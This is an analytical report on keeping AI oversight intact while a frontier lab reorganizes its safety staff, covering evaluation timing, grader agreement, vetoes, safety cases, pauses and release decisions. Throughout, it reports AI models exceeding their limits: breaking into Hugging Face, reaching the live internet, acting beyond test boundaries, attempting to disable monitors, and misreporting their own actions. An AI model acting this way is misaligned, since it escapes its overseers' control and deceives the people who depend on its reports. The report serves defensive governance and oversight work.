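Each design can borrow from the other. A separate team can have access to every experiment's records and take part in planning meetings. Someone outside research can set the pay and promotion of staff inside it. The disagreement is about how well these protections work in practice. Access to records helps little if nobody explains what they mean, and an independent pay review may not reassure someone who has to work beside an angry research director for years.

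Dividing the duties is probably better than handing them all over. People who build safeguards and train models to behave well gain a lot from working inside research, but those who decide whether a test result is acceptable or whether a run should stop need a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date. No study in the earlier sections compares the two designs directly, so this conclusion rests mostly on accident inquiries and on what each job requires.

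OpenAI's September guidelines already mix the two approaches. The senior leader of a training run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in that leader's performance review, according to 卜. The dissent report has to come from another team, and the head of safety can veto a run without anyone else's approval. But the head of safety reports to the vice president of research and safety, so a veto could mean refusing something the head's own manager wants.

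Outside evaluators add independence, but they don't replace a lab's own experts. HSE advises companies that contract out safety-critical work to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough in-house technical skill to judge the work. If Larkfield dissolves its evaluation team and relies on outsiders, it still needs someone who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

A lab can partly judge how well its oversight design is working by reviewing past objections. If safety staff have never delayed a run, they may have solved every problem early or learned not to ask for delays. Written objections that changed a plan would favor the first explanation. It would also help to know what happened to the people who objected.

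### Measures to record before the change starts

HSE recommends tracking how well a company controls its risks instead of waiting for accidents. A chemical plant, for example, could track overtime or its maintenance backlog. HSE wants measurement to begin before the change so that later figures can be compared with earlier ones. A lab should ideally start before it announces the reorganization, since people may begin leaving or keeping quiet as soon as they hear about it.

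| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered alerts | Share of alerts, including planted ones, without a decision in 30 minutes | Staff may dismiss alerts quickly to meet the limit |
| Overdue evaluations | Evaluations past the date set before the change | Managers may move the dates or shorten the tests |
| Vacant posts | Duties without a permanent owner or a trained deputy | An interim appointment can make a gap look closed |
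| Concerns raised | Number of concerns, and days until someone answers | A fall may mean fewer problems or more fear |

These measures can reveal a change much sooner than incident counts can. Suppose Larkfield has 200 priority alerts a month, and 8 of them normally go more than 30 minutes without a decision. Using the same Poisson formula and 5% limit as before, Larkfield would raise an alarm at 14 or more late decisions in a month. If late decisions became twice as common, it would have about a 73% chance of noticing in the first month, compared with a 21% chance of noticing a doubling in incidents after four months. The calculation again assumes that the cases are independent.

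The number of concerns raised is the hardest measure to interpret. If OpenAI's messages about its October dismissals discouraged disagreement, as the three researchers feared, that number would have fallen just when there was more to worry about. Larkfield could run a short anonymous survey before and after the change, asking staff whether they would stop a run without first asking their manager. If fewer say yes afterwards, a month with few reported concerns would not be reassuring.

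The lab should also decide beforehand what it will do if the figures get worse. Larkfield might keep the old evaluation team together until late decisions return to their usual level, and cancel the move if that hasn't happened within two months. Executives will find it much easier to agree to that before they announce the new organization chart.

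## When to run evaluations around a reorganization

Larkfield can keep its old evaluation team together for another two months, but the model will continue to change during that time. A lab's own rules require new evaluations at certain points in training, regardless of who is available to run them. Executives planning a reorganization need to know when those evaluations are due and how much to trust results from people who are about to leave or have just arrived.

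### What triggers an evaluation today

During training, the usual trigger for an evaluation is a jump in capability. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess various checkpoints at the end of a round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) to see whether the model has become materially more capable. They look at its size and general benchmark scores, among other things, and may run light versions of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets each signatory choose its own trigger points for lighter tests, which can be based on time, computing power, the stage of development or who has access to the model.

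Internal deployment is the next trigger for evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic both review a model before their staff start using it, but Anthropic can publish its analysis afterwards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows 30 days from when the company determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analyzed.

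Public release also triggers evaluations. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it, but can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Signatories of the EU code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. They don't have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that still apply, so a new team may rely on tests run entirely by people who have since left the lab.

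Other triggers are based on time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine company policies that cover how often to evaluate.

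These triggers depend on the model, its use or the date. None of them is a change of evaluators.

The EU code comes closest to requiring evaluations when a lab reorganizes. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something will materially undermine its adherence to the framework. Losing most of the people who run the tests could qualify, though the code's examples concern development methods, incidents and the models' risks. But the reassessment covers the lab's procedures, so a signatory could complete it without retesting the model.

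Anthropic has promised to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its risk reports, including temporary ones. It also says it should try hard to keep changes from significantly increasing risk, but only when the changes are "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)". If a reorganization increased risk for only a few months, the second commitment would not apply.

A lab could easily add the loss of key evaluators to the events that trigger an evaluation. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might stop holding, and this loss could be one of them. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which any company can copy, includes sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources. A lab that wrote down such standards could retest its model whenever departures left the team below them.

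### Why a new team can get a different result

Some evaluations hardly depend on who runs them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for ways to make a model misbehave. A new team that runs a fixed test with the same settings should get nearly the same score. An adversarial audit depends much more on the auditors' imagination and experience.

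Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities, can matter as much as the model itself. If a model succeeds at a certain break-in on 10% of attempts, letting it try 20 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing it succeed from 10% to 88%, if the attempts are independent. Experienced testers may also know which tools and instructions bring out the model's best work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so a test of one agent can greatly understate what a model can do. METR counts only seven company policies that cover elicitation, compared with 12 that cover safeguards for released models.

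Graders then have to interpret what the model did. Suppose an agent can't open a file, finds a copy in another folder and reads that instead. Graders may disagree about whether this is ordinary problem-solving or getting around a restriction. The old team may have settled such cases months ago in conversations that nobody wrote down. Automated graders are more consistent, but someone has to write their instructions and notice when they are out of date.

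Evaluators can reach different conclusions from identical scores about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and tightened security on that basis. Given the same results, evaluators who wanted proof that the model had reached the threshold could have waited to tighten security. OpenAI calls such decisions "a holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

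Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from the dangerous level, they can move the threshold. This is reasonable, since alerts that come too early waste effort. But new evaluators could move thresholds more freely than their predecessors did, without anyone changing the written rules. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

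Setting criteria in advance leaves less room for this. Georgetown University's research center CSET points out that signatories of the EU code have to define measurable levels of risk beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Before a reorganization, the old team could write down which results would make it raise the alarm, and why.

### Four schedules

Suppose Larkfield plans a six-week reorganization in the middle of a training run. On March 1, the old team finds that the model passes 48% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The score has been rising by 3 percentage points a week, and the lab's alert threshold is 60%.

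**Evaluate before the change.** The testers know the model, and their result gives the new team something to compare its own with. But it goes stale as training continues:

weeks until the alert = (alert threshold − latest score) / weekly gain

The model would reach the threshold in (60 − 48) / 3, or 4 weeks, which is two weeks before the reorganization ended. It may get there sooner, because capabilities can rise suddenly. Testing early makes most sense if the reorganization is short or the run is paused. The old team also needs enough time, because testers with a week left in their jobs may give the model fewer attempts and so find less.

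**Evaluate after the change.** This gives Larkfield a current result from the people who will have to act on it. However, the lab goes six weeks without a new result and may then be unable to interpret the one it gets. Suppose the new team tests the mid-April checkpoint and gets 50%. The model may have almost stopped improving, or the new team may be worse at drawing out its abilities:

change in score = change in the model + change in the testers

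The new team can separate the effect of changing testers from the change in the model by testing the March checkpoint as well. If it gets only 34% where the old team got 48%, the change of testers lowered the score by 14 points, and the model has improved by 16. The old team would probably have scored the April checkpoint at about 64%, which is above the alert threshold. This estimate assumes that the new team falls short by the same amount on both checkpoints, which may not be true if the model has learned something that only skilled testers can bring out.

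A lab can retest an old checkpoint even after the old team has gone, as long as it has kept the checkpoint, the test settings and the transcripts, so it should save them before the reorganization starts. Samwald and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping records before a serious incident: by the time a company learns of one, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten.

**Both teams should evaluate the same checkpoint** if the old team is still there, so they can compare results and discuss why they differ. They should record their results separately first, or the new team will just learn which answer the old team expects. Larkfield has to pay for extra staff time and computing, and the old team has to stay longer. The comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both teams share, such as a broken test that may give them the same wrong result.

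**Postponing the reorganization until the evaluation ends** is sensible if a release evaluation has two weeks left to run. But evaluations at a frontier lab never really end, because each new checkpoint may need another one. Larkfield could find a good reason to wait every month and never reorganize. Executives also can't postpone a change caused by a resignation. Waiting prolongs whatever problem the reorganization was supposed to solve, and staff who know that their posts will disappear may leave in the meantime.

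A lab can also delay the training instead of the reorganization. In August 2026, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations. It did this for security and alignment reasons and acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A hold keeps the model from changing, so an evaluation of its latest checkpoint stays current for longer.

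No study has compared these schedules at an AI lab. For a planned reorganization during training, having both teams test the same checkpoint is probably the best default, because it is the only schedule that tests the new team while the old one can still help. The overlap adds the least work just after a round of post-training, when the lab may be testing the model anyway. If the old team has already left, the new one should retest an old checkpoint before anyone relies on its results for a newer one.

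### When two teams grade the same transcripts

Larkfield chooses the overlap. Both teams read the same 200 transcripts of the model's behavior in tests and flag those that show it getting around a restriction.

| | New team flags | New team clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old team flags | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Old team clears | 5 | 160 | 165 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The teams agree on 180 transcripts, or 90%. That sounds good, but most transcripts show nothing wrong, so two careless teams that cleared nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

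kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The old team flags 17.5% of transcripts and the new team flags 12.5%. If they flagged at random at those rates, they would both flag about 2% of transcripts (0.175 × 0.125) and both clear about 72% (0.825 × 0.875), so they would agree by chance on about 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.61. That is on the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

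The main problem, which neither figure shows, is that the new team missed 15 of the 35 transcripts the old team flagged, or 43%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 59%. The new team is probably more lenient. The old team alone flagged 15 transcripts and the new team alone flagged 5, and a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if neither team were stricter.

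Adding easy cases would make both figures look better. If the teams had graded 2,000 transcripts and both had cleared all the additional ones, they would have agreed on 99% and kappa would have risen to 0.66, even though the new team would still have missed the same 15.

Larkfield shouldn't assume that the old team was right, because long-serving graders can be too strict or have outdated ideas about what is dangerous. A third group should review the 20 disputed transcripts, mixed with some that both teams flagged and some that both cleared, without knowing who flagged what. Suppose the reviewers confirm all 20 that both teams flagged. Their decisions on the disputed ones could then lead to opposite conclusions:

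| Reviewers uphold | Real problems | Old team caught | New team caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of the old team's 15 and 4 of the new team's 5 | 36 | 32 (89%) | 24 (67%) |
| 3 of the old team's 15 and 4 of the new team's 5 | 27 | 23 (85%) | 24 (89%) |

In the first case, the new team isn't ready. In the second, it is slightly better than the old team and raises far fewer false alarms. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.61 in both cases.

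The table leaves out problems that both teams missed. If the reviewers check 40 of the 160 transcripts that both teams cleared and find no problems, the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if ten of the 160 contained problems, a random check of 40 would miss all ten about 5% of the time.

If the reviewers mostly side with the old team, Larkfield should look at what the missed transcripts have in common. For example, 11 of the 15 might involve an agent reading a copy of a file it wasn't allowed to open. That would suggest a missing rule, which the old team could write down in an afternoon. If the misses have nothing in common, the new graders probably need more practice. Severity matters too, because missing one agent that tried to disable its monitor could be worse than missing the other 14. In the meantime, Larkfield can follow up on every transcript that either team flags. That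 means checking only 40 transcripts instead of 35, and it would catch problems that either team would miss alone.

The new team should then grade a fresh set of transcripts, since it now knows the answers to the first one. For Larkfield to be 95% confident that the team misses fewer than 10% of real problems, the team would need to catch all 29 of 29 confirmed cases. Even a team that misses only 2% of problems would fail this test 44% of the time. A larger set that allows a few misses would be fairer, and the lab could build one from confirmed cases in its past evaluations.

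Grading the same transcripts doesn't test elicitation, though. If the old team produced all 200, the new team may learn to grade them perfectly but still be unable to get the model to misbehave. Each team should also produce its own transcripts from the same checkpoint, and both should grade the full collection. If both teams find far fewer problems in the new team's transcripts than in the old team's, the new team needs help with its prompts and tools rather than its grading.

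### What outside evaluators can carry across the change

An outside evaluator's staff and methods don't change just because a lab reorganizes. If METR or a government institute tests a model with the same methods before and after the reorganization, Larkfield can be more confident that a difference in the results comes from the model.

To provide that continuity, outsiders need access while the model is still in training. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Later that year, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, jointly tested a version of OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software development capabilities before its release. A single test like that is a useful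 check on a model, but it can't show whether the lab's own results shifted when its evaluators changed.

In 2026, the American government also gets access to models late in their development. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A reorganization in the middle of training could be over by then. The American and British government institutes also changed in 2025, when both got new names and priorities.

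METR has gained deeper access to companies. Besides joining OpenAI's embedded assessments, it received internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. So an evaluator can learn a lot about a lab and still be unable to show the public the evidence behind its concerns.

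Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request reviews. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They review the company's evidence and reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to test the model, so even a careful reviewer may not notice that a new evaluation team has failed to draw out a dangerous ability.

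Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company "may" seek outside help but is not required to. Executives can therefore drop it when they are busy, which is likely to happen during a reorganization.

Outside testing adds work and risk. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that two testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. Those boundaries matter more in cyber evaluations that deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. A lab that sends a model to outside testers during a reorganization needs someone available to respond if a tester reports that the model has gone beyond the test's boundaries.

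Larkfield would benefit most from outside evaluators if it brought them in before the reorganization. They could test the checkpoint that both teams are testing, then a later one after the new team has taken over. They could also keep a set of confirmed transcripts that the new team has never seen, use it to check the team's grading every few months, and report the results directly to the board. After the October dispute over contact with METR, the lab should put in writing what its staff may tell the evaluators.

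## Deciding whether to train, use or release a model during the change

Evaluators can report what a model does, but someone else has to decide whether to keep training it, let staff use it or release it. A lab that is reorganizing its oversight should make these decisions separately, because they put different people at risk and some are easier to undo than others.

Continuing a training run mainly endangers whoever the model could reach if it escaped. Halting the run loses the lab little except time, because it can keep the latest checkpoint, but the lab cannot undo a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

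Internal use exposes the lab's own code, messages and infrastructure to the model. The lab can withdraw access within minutes, but this doesn't undo changes the model has already made. If the model wrote part of the monitoring system, someone has to find that code and check it. Published rules for internal use are often limited. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released, but includes internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

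A release exposes customers to risk, along with many people who never chose to use the model. The lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but by then customers may have built products on it and criminals may have used it.

### Conditions for going ahead

Four conditions seem reasonable for each decision, and they should get stricter as the decision gets harder to undo. They are based on failures in other industries and at OpenAI, but no study has tested them.

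| Condition | Continue training | Use internally | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person holds the veto | That person or a deputy is reachable at any hour | That person has approved each system the model can reach | That person has read the evidence and doesn't report to the head of the product |
| Staff answer alerts on time | They met the time limit on planted alerts in the past two weeks | They also monitor all use of the model with tools | They have also coped with a simulated surge of reports from outside |
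| Evaluations are current | The latest checkpoint is well below the alert threshold | The team now in charge has tested the version staff will use | The team now in charge and an outside evaluator have tested the final version |
| The lab has practiced stopping | Staff have stopped a job by hand this month | Staff have revoked the model's access and passwords in a drill | Staff have moved users back to the previous model in a drill |

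If Larkfield has never practiced moving users back to an older model, it can keep training, but it shouldn't release anything. A lab should use a recent test, rather than a manager's assurance, to show that it meets each condition. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

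Labs already publish conditions for halting development and deployment. According to METR, these apply when a developer's safeguards are too weak to manage the risk. If the people who run a safeguard leave, it can become too weak even if the model hasn't changed.

### When a post is vacant

Giving every reviewer a veto has the same effect as requiring every reviewer's approval, until one of them leaves. Under the veto rule, the lab then goes ahead with the model because nobody can cast the vacant post's veto, while under the approval rule it waits for the missing approval.

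*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules, proposed requiring approval from all four of its designated groups before a risky deployment or before development continued past a checkpoint. Each group could also halt everything in an emergency. The commentary cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it. It also conceded that a company that isn't committed to such a scheme can easily ignore it.

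A sensible default depends on the decision:

- For training, a deputy named in advance takes over the veto immediately. If there is no deputy, the lab saves a checkpoint and pauses the run within a day.
- For internal use, models keep the access they already have as long as staff are answering alerts on time. No new model gets access, and no existing model gets more.
- For release, nothing new goes out until the board has confirmed someone in the post, at least temporarily. Updates that only tighten safeguards are exempt, since holding them back would make users less safe.

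The chief executive should not fill the vacancy personally, because they would then be checking their own decision. The board should also choose the permanent successor, or at least approve the choice. An acting head of safety who wants the permanent job may hesitate to refuse a launch if the executive in charge of that launch will decide who gets the job.

Because a vacancy can block a release under these defaults, executives have a reason to appoint the first person willing to approve the release. The handover tests described earlier offer some protection because they check whether an acting head can explain past decisions, and someone who can't isn't ready to make new ones.

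### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines are partly a plan. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, according to 卜.

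The training team starts by writing a case for why it believes the run is safe. The case has to cover how training discourages bad behavior, how the company contains the model, and how monitors would catch a problem. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team responds. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

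Once training begins, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the safety case.

The written dissent should remain useful after its author leaves more often than most forms of oversight, because a successor can read the objection and the reply. A doubt voiced in a meeting may be forgotten once the person who raised it is gone. Someone still has to keep checking whether the reply holds as the model changes, so each open objection needs a new owner when its author leaves. A merger of the author's team with the training team is harder to repair, because the author then has the same manager as the people training the model. In that case, the lab should find a new author.

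The vetoes are more fragile. Suppose each of three reviewers would independently spot a dangerous flaw 60% of the time:

chance that all miss it = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

With one post vacant, the chance that every reviewer misses a flaw rises from 6.4% to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Combining two of the jobs has the same effect, even if the organization chart still shows three titles. Real reviewers all read the same safety case and will tend to miss the same flaws, so three of them would probably miss more than 6.4% of flaws, and losing one would matter less than this calculation suggests.

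Losing a reviewer can also look like an improvement, because executives will notice shorter delays long before the flaws that got through. If each reviewer wrongly blocks a sound run 10% of the time, three reviewers block 27% of sound runs and two block 19%.

OpenAI's July merger may have weakened one of the vetoes, because the head of safety now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. If Glaese is the research executive on the review, she holds one veto and the head of safety, her subordinate, holds another.

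The automatic pause is most effective against departures because it works even when nobody answers. It is less effective against confusion, as Larkfield's 3:00 a.m. exercise showed. The guidelines would protect a changing team better if they required two named people to record why it was safe to restart before the pause could be lifted.

Responsibility can also lapse when the executive who leads a training run leaves. OpenAI holds that executive accountable for the safety case, so a successor inherits someone else's argument and should have to sign it again or rewrite it. The board's Safety and Security Committee should also have access to the safety cases, but it has had turnover too. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the committee's original members in May 2024 included five senior technical and safety staff, and that by 2025 only two of them still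 had the same or similar jobs.

OpenAI's guidelines soon applied to an actual departure. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, had co-led the safety cases program, according to the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that if conduct "considered normal last month" was now grounds for dismissal, staff would have to guess what was allowed. OpenAI disputes their account of the firings. But staff who are guessing will probably write milder dissent reports, and reviewers would not be able to tell what was missing.

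### What a safety case should assume about people

A safety case usually depends on staff as well as software. If it relies on engineers answering alerts within 30 minutes, losing half of those engineers undermines it just as a security flaw would. A lab could list such assumptions in the case and pause the training run when one stops being true.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support a broader approach of this kind in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They compared safety cases for AI with those in aerospace, nuclear power and other industries, where engineers maintain the argument from early design until the system is retired. They found that much of the AI work focuses on showing that a finished model is safe to deploy because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. They also disagree with earlier research that, as they read it, treats arguments about a developer's organization and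 culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They think a safe organization matters more when the model is more capable.

A safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company was going to do. This happened with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, and it contributed to a fatal crash. A reorganization makes this more likely because the people writing and checking the case have less time.

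In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can guide these decisions at all. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers under heavy pressure to let work continue will fall back on unprincipled judgments. Companies would then carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. The proposal Westover discusses lets outside auditors halt development, which is a stronger check than OpenAI's internal review.

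If Westover is right about how much judgment is involved, a change of reviewer matters more. Two executives weighing an ambiguous argument about a model may be less likely to agree than two engineers checking a bridge against an agreed standard. A lab shouldn't assume that the new head of safety would approve a run that the old one approved.

### How other labs approve releases

OpenAI's September guidelines cover training. Its Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final say on releases, although the board can reverse the decision. On paper, more people can block a training run than a release, even though a release is harder to undo than a training run is to halt. OpenAI has been revising the framework since August and could correct this imbalance.

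Google DeepMind relies more on committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" have to approve, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Such bodies include its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

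Losing a head of safety would affect these procedures differently. At OpenAI, the release could go ahead on schedule because the chief executive doesn't need the advisory group's participation. A Google DeepMind council could lose one member and still meet, but the rule doesn't specify which council has to approve, so a reorganization could move the decision to a more lenient council without breaking it. Anthropic's directors and trustees would stay in place during a staff reshuffle, which makes them the most stable check of the three, but they would still depend on that staff to report the test results.

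### Two pauses and a canceled launch

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's August statement. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

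OpenAI restarted the work in stages. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each remaining job individually, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI gave no number or date for that condition, so outsiders couldn't tell when the company had met it.

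The organization was changing at the same time. Jain had become interim head in July, and the disputed breakup of the Preparedness team came at the end of that month. A pause gives a new leader time to learn the role, but restarting dozens of jobs one at a time also means making dozens of decisions early in that leader's tenure.

The September pause came after an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet on September 20 through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

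This time OpenAI gave clearer conditions for restarting. It would verify that the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks on the system. Both conditions concern the network, not who would oversee the models afterwards.

Training resumed on October 1, three days after OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines. According to Bot Mutiny, news of David Robinson's resignation followed on October 3, and reports of the three dismissals had also appeared by October 4. The rules for approving a run therefore changed just before the restart, and the staff changed at about the same time. A lab in that position should confirm at the restart that everyone in the original safety case still has the job that the case assigns them.

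During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about its safeguards. In September, it also stopped evaluating its most capable models. That was sensible while containment was in doubt, but a lab that pauses because of a reorganization should usually keep evaluating so that its new team has some practice before the pause ends.

OpenAI canceled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. Geo News (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its actions accurately. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. A model that misreports its actions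 is especially hard to supervise when it works on its own.

OpenAI never resumed that launch and moved on to other models. Its safety newsroom lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. The cancellation came at most weeks before the planned launch and a few months after OpenAI reorganized its safety staff, so a reorganized team can still stop a release. This is only one decision, though, and problems this visible may be easier to act on than ambiguous ones.

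### The case for delay

Delay gives a new team time to find what it doesn't know. It also eases the pressure to release on time, a common reason for ignoring warnings. Months before OpenAI's agents went rogue, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't doing enough about security. Executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A new head of safety with little standing would find it even harder to win that argument.

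A lab can compare the cost of waiting with the harm it might prevent. Delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of a serious failure × harm from that failure > weekly cost of delay × weeks

Suppose each week of delay costs Larkfield $20 million, and a serious failure would do $2 billion of harm, $500 million of it to Larkfield itself. A four-week delay costs $80 million, so it pays off if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 4 percentage points. But if Larkfield counts only its own losses, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 16 points. A lab that considers only its own losses will release too early, which is one reason to give the board or an outside body a say in the decision.

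### The case against delay

The usual objection to holding a model back is that a lab doing so alone can lose ground to rivals. OpenAI has made this argument and said its own pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act together, with governments changing the incentives. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that customers would wait longer for agents capable of complex work.

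This argument is stronger against a long unilateral pause than against waiting a few weeks for someone to learn a job. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. The gap between two American labs may be much smaller, so Larkfield could lose some customers by waiting a month. But OpenAI canceled a major launch and within a month published a safety report on another model, which suggests that a large lab can survive one missed date.

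Delay can also keep a safer model from users. Suppose Larkfield's current model causes 3 incidents per million sessions and its replacement would cause 2. With 10 million sessions a week, a four-week delay means 40 extra incidents. Larkfield should take that seriously, but also check that a change of testers doesn't explain the lower figure. The lab could also add the replacement's better safeguards to the current model while it waits.

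If a pause has no end condition, staff who can't work may leave, and executives may eventually end the pause because they are tired of it. Larkfield should say at the start what would end the pause, who will decide, and when they will next review it. If the pause is for a vacant post, it might end once an acting head has passed the handover tests. If that hasn't happened after three weeks, the board should decide whether to extend the pause, and the paused work should not restart automatically.

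A lab may have to reorganize immediately, for example to remove a manager who has hidden test results or to replace a monitoring team that keeps missing serious alerts. Waiting would leave the danger in place, so the lab should slow the model's training or rollout rather than delay the reorganization.

### Three weeks before release

Suppose Larkfield's head of safety resigns on June 1, and the lab plans to release a model on June 22. The deputy has attended release reviews but has never refused a release. The cyberattack evaluation is finished, but an audit of whether the model deceives users is half done. Staff answer alerts on time, but they have never practiced moving users back to the previous model.

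Larkfield should first find out why the head of safety left. If the head left because of this release, the resignation is effectively a dissent report, and the board should hear the objections directly. If the head is moving abroad for family reasons, they may still be able to advise Larkfield for a few hours a week until the release.

The board then gives the deputy the veto in writing, and Larkfield compares its options. In this invented example, the model has a 10% chance of having a serious undiscovered flaw. Releasing a flawed model to everyone would do 100 units of harm, while a limited release of it to a few hundred vetted customers for four weeks would do 2 units.

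In a limited release, the vetted customers might discover a flaw 60% of the time if it makes the model malfunction in ordinary work, such as by deleting files. They might discover it only 10% of the time if it lets criminals misuse the model, because customers have no reason to attempt such misuse. Four more weeks of testing by Larkfield's staff would find either kind of flaw half the time.

| Option | Expected harm if the flaw is a malfunction | Expected harm if the flaw enables misuse |
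|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone on June 22 | 10 | 10 |
| Limited release without further testing | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Four-week delay with further testing | 5 | 5 |
| Limited release with further testing | 2.2 | 4.7 |

For the limited release without further testing, the first figure is 0.1 × (2 + 0.4 × 100). This option does slightly better than delay on malfunctions because vetted customers are good at finding them, but it barely helps with misuse.

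Combining a limited release with further testing looks best in both columns if Larkfield has enough people. The same depleted team would have to answer customers' reports and finish the deception audit. If the extra work meant that testing found only a quarter of flaws instead of half, expected harm would rise to 3.2 for a malfunction and about 7 for misuse. Delay would then be safer against misuse and simpler for a new leader to manage.

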